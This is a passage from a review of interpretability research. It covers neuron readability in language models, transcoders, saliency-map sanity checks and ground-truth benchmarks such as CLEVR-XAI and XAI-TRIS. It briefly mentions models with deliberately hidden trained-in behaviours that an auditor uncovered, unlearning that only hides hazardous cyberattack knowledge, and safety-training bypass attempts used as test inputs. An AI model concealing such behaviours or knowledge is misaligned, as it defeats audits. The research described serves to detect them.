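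The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next word. If the loss starts at 2.00, a rise of 2.9% takes it to 2.06, and the typical probability of the right word falls from 13.5% to 12.8%. That change is modest if it affects all words alike, but the same average could come from a rise of 5.8 on one word in a hundred and no change elsewhere, which would ruin those predictions. The bed unit in the scene classifier is another example of an average hiding this kind of damage.

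The 92.2% figure also excludes the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the experiment left unchanged. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert is included. When all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them for the same loss. The result still holds after this correction, but it is less striking.

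Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In the image classifier that Oikarinen and Weng studied, however, weaker activations accounted for most of a channel's effect. If the new finding is right, people who describe a language model's neuron from its strong activations are at least looking at the activations that matter most. They still need to look at more than the top five or ten examples.

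To find out what a neuron does at those extremes, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They grouped its firings into modes, which are sets of firings with the same computational role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic.

In other mixture-of-experts models, neurons look selective partly because of the router. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them, and those are often alike. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. It hasn't yet run this check on the model in the Goodfire paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

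### Is random text a demanding contrast?

AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

This is easier than it sounds. One neuron in the paper responds mainly to Colorado. Suppose its description said "US states", which is far too broad, and 2% of random passages mention some other state. Given equal numbers of Colorado passages and random ones, a judge who follows the description would get all the Colorado passages and 98% of the random ones right, for an accuracy of 99%. If the random passages were replaced with passages about Utah and Texas, the accuracy would be 50%. The tests on known units showed that a few random inputs rarely expose a description that is too broad, so an accuracy of 95%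 is little evidence that these descriptions are narrow enough.

High accuracy on a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing examples also overstates how well a description would find firings in ordinary text, where firings are rare. The airplane unit in the scene classifier had the same problem.

The paper's other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token where it fires strongly. Putting the simulated values into the network undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, if removal did 10 units of damage and the best possible simulation would undo 8, the simulated values would undo about 5.8. As with OpenAI's ablation score, a description scores well if it leads to accurate simulation of the activations that the network depends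 on.

In the other test, a model wrote new text from the descriptions, and the text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Text about US states in general probably wouldn't beat the collection's best Colorado passage. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what makes a neuron fire strongly, but a description could do well on this test and still omit a second, rarer subject that the neuron responds to, such as tornadoes for the Colorado neuron.

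*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that tests should include unfamiliar situations, because one purpose of this research is to anticipate what models will do in them. The post suggests invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of nonsense, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safety training. It also proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. If a neuron fires on Colorado in a passage about Colorado, the explanation may add very little.

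### Where a fact is

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that hold particular facts. They scored BERT's MLP neurons by how much each contributed to filling the gap in a factual sentence, and called the top ones "knowledge neurons". Silencing these made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis have to do with Knowledge?*, replied that the same editing methods also change grammatical behaviour. They argued that the neurons store patterns of language, which may be readable but are not knowledge.

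The newer results mostly support the critics. The method that finds neurons for Texas also finds neurons for "has" and "have", so a high score is not evidence that a neuron holds a fact. The John neuron contributes to two unrelated facts. It supplies only the name, but it could be mistaken for a knowledge neuron if scored on either fact.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So facts are distributed in a similar way to ski resorts in the scene classifier, which the network recognised from units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern code for cats and buses was different, because a neuron in it makes sense only alongside the others.

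This is little help to someone who wants to remove a fact, because each of the fact's neurons may serve other facts too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models after "unlearning", training meant to erase hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### More neurons for every token

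The sparsity figures from Goodfire came from one model. To see how they change with size, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. For the models without experts, the results were:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
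|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The *share* of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Large models therefore look cleaner by share but harder to read by number, and both sides can cite a true figure from the same experiment.

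These counts differ greatly from the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed in a model of 8 billion weights, because those neurons only had to explain the choice between "have" and "has". A circuit for that choice can leave everything the two verbs share at its average value. The loss depends on everything that goes into predicting the next word, including topic, style, grammar and ruling out the thousands of words that would not fit.

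The counts may be higher than necessary, because inneratom-ai kept the neurons with the strongest activations, and ranking them by effect would probably require fewer. The rising count means that a complete account of one prediction has more parts in a larger model, though not that each neuron is harder to read. A person could hardly read 286,000 descriptions for every token.

### What the neurons miss

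Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input, using a few active features from a long list. Many of these features duplicated single neurons. In the later layers of the models they tested, these duplicates made up around half of all feature activations, and often more.

Training a transcoder twice gave further evidence. Of the features in a 32,000-feature transcoder, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. This suggests that most of what a transcoder finds reliably can already be found in single neurons. In a transcoder with a million features, however, fewer than half of the repeatable features were copies of neurons, so larger transcoders seem to find some stable structure that single neurons don't have.

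Neurons most clearly fall short on two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 such phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the target phrase 75.6% of the time. The figure was close to zero for neurons, though it rose to 20.1% in a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. The low figures for neurons fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers spread phrases like "social security" over several neurons. A probe on neurons still scored 0.988 out of 1 for telling the phrases apart from other text, another case of a probe finding information in a unit that isn't dedicated to it.

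Readability also depends on how strongly a neuron activates on the examples we look at. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at the strongest activations, but noticeably harder to interpret when examples came from the whole activation range. They conclude that neurons are polysemantic over broad ranges. This agrees with Cammarata's remark that weak activations bring in extra topics, though he would call most of those topics related.

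The strongest evidence for real mixing comes from a network with known parts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model designed to have readable neurons, and describes training an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the model's own. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the original ones. This test has a great advantage over the audits of Qwen because the right units were already known. But the copy had to reproduce a function learned by a network of a different design, which may force more mixing than ordinary training would. The result therefore shows that dense neurons can be badly mixed, but not that Qwen's are.

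### Readable parts of a large computation

The 2026 results don't contradict the BERT illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested entries in the residual stream, which the 2026 studies don't claim are readable. Their warning about relying on one text collection also applies to any unit, including neurons. The 2026 results do overturn the general assumption that a language model's MLP neurons are arbitrary mixtures and that researchers must train a second network before they can start interpreting the model. Arora and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who proposes such a network to compare it with the neurons first.

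Hilton's objection is about how much of a model's computation anyone can follow. A neuron labelled "Texas" contributes to an answer about Austin, but the label doesn't explain how the model got from Dallas to Texas or what would have happened with a less familiar city. Arora and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. Their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. Some neurons may not represent a concept at all. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work on neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is, whatever the prediction is about.

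The connections between readable parts can also mislead. Suppose one neuron writes "Texas" and a later one reads a direction that overlaps with it slightly. The weights show a link between them, even if the two never fire on the same text. Turner and colleagues note that many such links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, went unused across millions of tokens. Those links were between learned features, but neurons read from and write to the same crowded stream, so they could have the same problem. Even with perfect descriptions of the neurons at both ends of each link, someone tracing a computation from the weights alone would still have to work out which links the model uses.

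A partial reading is enough for some purposes. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

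## Heatmaps scored against known pixels

A heatmap can look convincing without showing what a network has learned. If the bright areas in a heatmap of a bird photograph fall on the bird, a method that only traced outlines could have produced much the same picture. Researchers therefore make images in which they know which pixels decide the answer, and score heatmaps by how well they pick out those pixels. They have found serious weaknesses in popular methods this way, though they disagree about whether one common result should count as a mistake.

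### Heatmaps from a scrambled network

Most of the methods in these tests start from the network's score for one answer and work backwards to the pixels:

- **Gradient:** how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.
- **Gradient × input:** the gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value.
- **Integrated Gradients:** the average gradient over a series of images that run from a baseline (usually black) to the real picture, multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline.
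- **Guided Backprop:** the gradient, except that the method discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back.
- **Grad-CAM:** a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from Guided Backprop.
- **Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP):** the score itself, shared out backwards layer by layer according to how much each neuron contributed.

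Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and made new heatmaps at each step. A scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so a heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, however many layers the researchers scrambled.

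They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training pictures. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape had no connection with its label.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by strength stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer correlated with those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives partly because these methods multiply by the input. A black pixel has a value of zero, so its product with any gradient is zero, and a white digit on a black background will show up in the map whatever the weights are. Some of the heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector,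 a simple filter that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a network.

A map of meaningless noise would pass this check if the noise depended on the weights, so passing it proves little. Failing it is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, the maps for a trained and a random network may look alike partly because there is nothing else to highlight.

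### Questions about one object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduces CLEVR-XAI, a dataset that also uses pictures with several objects and is built from an existing set of computer-drawn scenes. Each of the dataset's 10,000 images shows three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. The shapes vary in colour, size and material, and often partly hide one another. The network receives an image and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of.

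The answer to each of 39,761 simple questions depends on a single object. The program that draws the scene records which pixels belong to that object, and these pixels are the ground-truth mask. A different question about the same image has a different mask, so a method can't score well by highlighting whatever stands out.

Another 100,000 questions involve several objects, and it is less clear which of them a heatmap should highlight. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the smallest mask contains only the cube. A larger mask adds the objects to the cube's left, and a still larger one adds every object that the question's steps pick out, such as other grey objects. Arras and colleagues scored heatmaps against all these masks.

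They used two scores:

mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / relevance in the whole image

rank accuracy = number of the K most relevant pixels that are inside the mask / K

K is the number of pixels in the mask. Suppose that an image has only 16 pixels, that the object covers the four in bold, and that a method gives these relevance values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
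| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **6** | **5** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **4** | **1** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values add up to 20, of which 16 are inside the mask, so the mass accuracy is 0.80. The four highest values are 6, 5, 4 and 3, and three of them are inside, so the rank accuracy is 0.75. If the stray 3 in the corner were 23 instead, the mass accuracy would fall to 16/40 = 0.40, but the rank accuracy would still be 0.75. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would have a mass accuracy of 0.25, the mask's share of the image, so it is easier to score well on large objects.

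### Which methods found the object

The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For those answers, some of the average scores were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, all objects in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
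| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The order was much the same for the complex questions, where LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 even with the smallest mask.

These are best-case figures. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the red, green and blue values, then reported the variant and combination that scored highest on the benchmark. Other variants could score much lower. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black one, probably because the grey background differs from black and so is assigned relevance. One standard version of LRP also did very poorly when applied to every layer. Someone with an ordinary photograph has no mask to tune against, so they might easily pick a bad variant.

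Samek also had a stake in the result. In an article from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, he says that LRP came out of a project he ran with Klaus-Robert Müller and that he was extremely happy it did well. A method's inventors tend to know which variants are worth trying, which is an advantage in a comparison that reports only the best variant. His stake doesn't make the scores wrong, and the data and code are public.

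The ranking is nearly the reverse of what the randomised-weight check would suggest. Guided Backprop failed that check but did fairly well here, while Grad-CAM passed it and came last. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network's weights takes it too far from the predictions people want explained.

The scores for different masks are more direct evidence that Guided Backprop responds to the network here. On average, it put 58% of its relevance on the target and 72% on objects of any kind, so the target received about four fifths of the relevance that fell on objects. Every scene has at least three objects, so an edge detector, which ignores the question, would put about a third on the target at best. For Grad-CAM, that share is 28%. Its coarse map is probably part of the reason, because its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target covered more than 1,000 pixels.

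These scores assume, as tests with planted evidence generally do, that the network gets its answer from the pixels in the mask. But the network might, for example, work out an object's shape from its shadow, which the mask leaves out. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The best methods' scores rose by at most about 0.02, which suggests that shadows made little difference.

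### Shapes hidden in noise

CLEVR-XAI's plain background makes the objects easy to find. In real photographs, the background varies and its pixels are related to one another, and *XAI-TRIS* (2023) tests methods under those conditions. Its images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. As Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe it, the network has to sort the images into two classes in one of four problems:

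- **Linear:** One class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right. The program adds the shape to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** The shapes are in the same places, but the program multiplies them with the background.
- **Moved and rotated:** The T or L can be anywhere in the image and turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** Every image has both shapes. In one class the program adds both or subtracts both, and in the other it adds one and subtracts the other.

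The two ways of combining a shape with its background are

added: image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

multiplied: image = (1 − α × shape) × background

where α sets how strong the shape is. With random noise that averages zero, multiplying changes how much the pixels inside the shape vary, but not their average. A linear model compares weighted sums of pixels, so it can't tell the classes apart this way.

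Each of the four problems comes with three backgrounds, which makes twelve datasets. The backgrounds are independent noise in every pixel, the same noise after blurring, and photographs from ImageNet. The mask consists of the shapes' pixels. In the linear and multiplicative problems it covers both positions, because the absence of a T at the top left is as informative as the presence of an L at the bottom right.

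One of the metrics, called precision, is the same as CLEVR-XAI's rank accuracy. The other measures how far relevance would have to move to match the mask:

score = 1 − (average distance moved / longest distance in the image)

This score is based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how far a heatmap's relevance must move, on average, to match the mask. Suppose the mask is a single pixel at the edge of a 4 × 4 image, where the two farthest pixels are 4.24 pixels apart. If a heatmap puts 80% of its relevance on that pixel and 20% on its neighbour, the relevance must move 0.2 pixels on average, and the score is 1 − 0.2/4.24 = 0.95. If the stray 20% is three pixels away, the score drops to 0.86, whereas rank accuracy gives both heatmaps the same score.

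Neither metric fully accounts for a network that recognises a shape from a few of its pixels. A heatmap that highlighted only those pixels would be correct but would lose points for leaving out the rest of the shape. The EXACT platform, which collects several such benchmarks, therefore also uses mass accuracy.

The tests compare the methods with baselines that ignore the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original tests, the methods did not highlight the shapes consistently and edge detectors sometimes beat them. *EXACT* also reports that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines.

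For the linear and multiplicative problems, losing to an edge detector is worse than it sounds, because the edge detector can only find the shape that is present, while the mask also rewards highlighting the place where the other shape would have been. Even so, an edge detector ignores the network and so can't explain it, and a high score shows only that the important parts of these images have visible edges.

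### An input that helps without carrying information

Blurring the background makes a pixel just outside the T share some of its noise with a pixel inside it. The network can then subtract one from the other to make the shape clearer, so a good network will use the outside pixel even though it isn't in the mask.

The same thing can happen with just two inputs. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case like the following. The class z is 1 or −1, the noise d is 2 or −2, and all four combinations are equally common. The network receives x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d:

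| z | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The values of x₁ are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and their classes are −1, 1, −1 and 1, respectively. Any single threshold on x₁ gets at least one of the four wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. (A rule with several thresholds could separate them, but only because this noise has just two possible values.) x₂ alone doesn't help predict z, because z = 1 half the time for each value of x₂. But x₁ − x₂ always equals z, so it gives 100% accuracy.

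An input like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the class by itself, but it helps the network cancel noise in another input.

For a network that computes x₁ − x₂, gradient × input gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2 on the first row. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores, as does the usual version of SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value. All three methods give substantial credit to an input that is unrelated to the class.

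Wilming and colleagues worked out the general case, in which the noise varies continuously and is only partly shared. The best weight for x₂ is −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight for x₁, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of that noise. If c is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large as the noise in x₂, the weight for x₂ is 2.4 times as large as the weight for x₁, with the opposite sign. Ranking the inputs by the size of their weights would therefore put x₂ first, even though it is the uninformative one.

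They found that LIME and counterfactual explanations also give x₂ credit. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's answers near one input, while counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change to the input that alters the answer. The few methods that gave x₂ exactly zero credit all account for how the inputs vary together in the training data. One of them averages the network's output over all cases with the same value of x₂, and in the table that average is 0 for both values.

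By ablation, the two inputs are equally important, so this test would not reveal a problem with the other methods. Setting x₂ to zero in the trained network leaves only x₁, whose sign is right in half the rows, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Setting x₁ to zero also lowers it to 50%.

### Is credit to x₂ a mistake?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a method should call an input important only if that input, taken alone, has a statistical relationship with the target. The argument is based on how people use explanations. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good network will adjust each reading for the patient's age. If the explanation highlights age, a doctor may conclude that older patients are at greater risk, or may reject a good network for relying on something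 that seems irrelevant.

Similarly, a high score for gender in a hiring model might mean that the model discriminates, or that it uses gender to remove a gender difference from some other measurement. An auditor can't tell which from the score alone.

One could reply that the network does use x₂, since it can't reach 100% without it. How to assign credit is also debated for Shapley values, which require the researcher to decide what happens to inputs that are left out. The interventional version replaces those inputs without regard to the ones that remain, which breaks any correlation between the two groups. It gives credit only to inputs the model uses, so its supporters call it true to the model. The observational version respects the correlations in the data, and its supporters call it true to the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right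 in general and that the choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

Being true to the data in this sense doesn't solve the suppressor problem, though. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test. In their example,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

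where diabetes is 1 or 0, and the noise is typically about 10. Suppose that the reading is 135. If the patient ate 25 units of carbohydrate, we would expect 95 without diabetes and 135 with it, so diabetes is very likely. If the patient ate 125 units, we would expect 135 without diabetes, so it is very unlikely. A big breakfast therefore lowers the estimated risk for a given reading, and the observational Shapley values show carbohydrates counting against diabetes. Someone could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

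Much of the disagreement arises because "changing x₂" can mean two things. In the third row of the earlier table, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 2 and the output is −1. If we change only x₂ to −2, the output becomes 3 and the predicted class flips. But if the noise itself changes from 2 to −2, x₁ also changes, to −3, and the output is still −1. The network's calculation therefore depends on x₂, although its output is unrelated to x₂ in the data. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such cases call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

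Crediting x₂ is therefore faithful to what the network computes. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses. So a low score on *XAI-TRIS* with a blurred background is good evidence that a heatmap doesn't show where the class information is, but weaker evidence that it misdescribes the network. x₂ belongs on the list for a developer who wants to know which inputs a model needs, but not for a doctor looking for causes of a disease.

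The single-input rule also conflicts with the mask in *XAI-TRIS*'s own XOR problem. Each shape is added in half the images of either class and subtracted in the other half, so no pixel of either shape is related to the class by itself. Under a strict reading of the rule, none of these pixels could be important, yet the mask includes them all. Martin and Haufe agree that looking at one input at a time is not enough. XOR shows this, but their example, the product of two on/off inputs, doesn't quite, because switching on either input raises the chance of a 1 from a quarter to a half.

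*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect outside constructed examples is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Taking the noise out of the explanation

For a linear model, we can avoid crediting suppressors by measuring each input's covariance with the model's output instead of reading the weights. In the four-row example, the weights are 1 and −1, but the covariances are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Researchers call these covariances the pattern.

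*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to nonlinear networks with a method called PatternLocal. It approximates the network near one input with a linear model, for example using LIME, and then converts that model's weights into a pattern. On *XAI-TRIS*, it gave less credit to pixels outside the shapes than other methods did. This comparison needs the same caution as LRP's success on CLEVR-XAI, since the researchers tuned extensively on XAI-TRIS and Haufe helped create it.

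Another approach is to remove the correlations from the data before training. In the whitening study, Clark and colleagues tried five ways of doing this on 8 × 8 versions of the *XAI-TRIS* images and tested 16 attribution methods. Blurred backgrounds had lowered the scores, and three of the techniques raised the average nearly to its level with independent noise. This supports the idea that correlated noise causes many of the errors. But the improvement varied greatly between attribution methods and types of network.

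Removing correlations can also move information about the class into a former suppressor. One of the five techniques, partial regression, replaces each input with the part that the others can't predict. In the four-row example, x₂ becomes x₂ − 0.8x₁, which is −0.4, −1.2, 1.2 and 0.4 from top to bottom. The sign of this new input always reveals the class. A method would be right to credit it, but the mask still marks it as unimportant because it takes the place of the old x₂.

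Martin and Haufe solve this by using knowledge of causes. Their version of the Shapley value measures how much information breakfast would give about diabetes if someone had set the glucose level directly. It would give none, so carbohydrates get zero credit. But the researcher needs a diagram of what causes what, and nobody has one for the pixels of a photograph.

### Brain scans and text

The EXACT platform also includes more realistic images. One set starts from brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults and adds three to five artificial lesions, which are either round or irregular. The network has to classify them by shape, and the mask marks their positions. In experiments on these scans, explanations were better when more of the network had been trained beforehand on other images, especially images of the same kind.

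Far fewer datasets with known answers exist for text. In 2024, the EXACT team was still planning its text datasets. Haufe and colleagues describe one that now exists, a gender-balanced collection of texts that a model has to classify by gender. Researchers can use it to measure how well explanations find the relevant words and whether the explanations are biased.

### A watermark that carries no information

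In a well-known example from 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was much more common in horse pictures than in the other class, and researchers took the heatmap as evidence that the network had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LRP and four other settings or methods would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

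One study trained networks on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about which animal was pictured. The third had no watermarks.

The first group of networks did learn the shortcut. Their AUROC, here the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on pictures with the same bias. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. The researchers then compared heatmaps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using

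relative importance = average importance in the watermark's area / average importance in the whole image

Importance here is measured as an absolute value. For pictures without a watermark, the ratio was about 1. For pictures with one, it was about 2 in every group of networks. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, but whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without watermarks.

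The watermark may deserve some of this credit. Using its pixels can help a network trained with uninformative watermarks, because subtracting the watermark makes the animal underneath easier to identify. An unfamiliar watermark can also disrupt a network. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had one. So a heatmap that highlights the watermark may be right that those pixels affect the network's output, but it is very weak evidence that the network relies on the watermark to identify the animal, which is what people took the 2019 heatmap to show.

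The methods are harder to defend against a further experiment, in which Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well. But with one version of LRP and a gradient-based version of SHAP, the watermarked area received less importance than the same area did without a watermark. These methods seem to respond strongly to whether a pixel has a large number, even though the person who prepared the data chose arbitrarily whether large numbers stand for light or dark.

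CLEVR-XAI is less open to this objection because its questions ask about different objects in the same image, while the objects' brightness stays the same. Its network also had to distinguish between several objects that stood out about equally from a grey background. In a photograph where the important object is also the brightest or sharpest, a heatmap can highlight it either because it matters to the network's answer or because it stands out visually.

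## Making sure the network uses the feature that was planted

CLEVR-XAI and *XAI-TRIS* both assume that a trained network relies on the pixels that determine the label. But a network can get every answer right using only some of those pixels, or using something in the image that nobody meant to include. A heatmap that accurately shows what the network used then scores lower. Several groups have tried to prevent this by taking more control of the network, and some have written its weights themselves.

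### Two features, three networks

Suppose that every class 1 picture contains a square of 30 pixels and a dot of 10 pixels, and that class 0 pictures contain neither. Three networks could solve this task in different ways, with these outputs:

| Picture | Looks for the square | Looks for the dot | Averages the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and dot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
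| Dot only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The dataset has only the first two kinds of picture, so all three networks are right every time, including on new pictures from the same program.

Someone who knows that both shapes predict the label will put all 40 of their pixels in the mask. If the network uses only the dot, the correct heatmap highlights 10 pixels, so its intersection over union with the mask is 10/40 = 0.25. A heatmap that wrongly highlights both shapes gets 1. Mass accuracy is 1 for both heatmaps, because all the relevance is inside the mask. If the dot got into the pictures by accident and the mask covers only the square, the correct heatmap scores 0 on both measures.

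In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell two classes of image apart. Images in one class had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. Images in the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both perfectly. It was still right every time when shown only the edge objects, but only half the time when shown only the centre objects.

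The experiment had only one picture per class, so "half the time" means that the network classified both centre objects the same way. The objects could still have influenced its output a little. But the result shows that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network uses everything in the mask.

### Graphs with a second answer

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made this objection about networks that work on graphs in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). A graph is a set of nodes joined by connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph network keeps a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it using the neighbouring nodes' lists.

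Researchers usually tested explanations of these networks by planting a small shape in a random graph. A common choice was a "house" of five nodes, which is a square with a triangular roof. A good explanation was supposed to highlight the whole house. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, sets out four problems that Faber and colleagues found with such tests:

- **A default answer:** If one class has shape A and the other has shape B, the network can answer "A" unless it finds B. It never looks for A, so no explanation should highlight it.
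- **Redundant evidence:** Part of a shape may be enough. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* makes this point about the house, which a network can recognise from the square or the triangle alone.
- **Trivial explanations:** Simply highlighting a node's nearest neighbours may score well without any reference to the network.
- **An unsuitable network:** The network may have learned the task badly, or its design may force it to process parts of the graph that have nothing to do with the label.

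They also criticised the main alternative, which is to remove the highlighted part and see whether the output changes. This test can miss a shape that the network uses if a second shape is enough to produce the same answer, just as silencing one of two duplicate neurons can leave the output unchanged.

Faber and colleagues still preferred tests with known answers and built three new ones to avoid these problems. Two explanation methods designed for graphs did poorly on them. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three.

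Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found unintended shortcuts in several existing datasets. In one, each graph contains either a house or a ring of five nodes. The house has six connections and the ring has five. In a graph of 25 nodes, the extra connection raises the average number of connections per node from 2 to 2.08. A network can therefore separate the classes perfectly from this average alone, without recognising either shape. Three of the four datasets they checked had a shortcut of this kind.

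They trained three types of graph network, all of which reached 100% accuracy on test data. They then scored explanations against the planted shape and against the nodes with more than three connections, which push the average up. For the house and ring dataset, the AUROC scores were:

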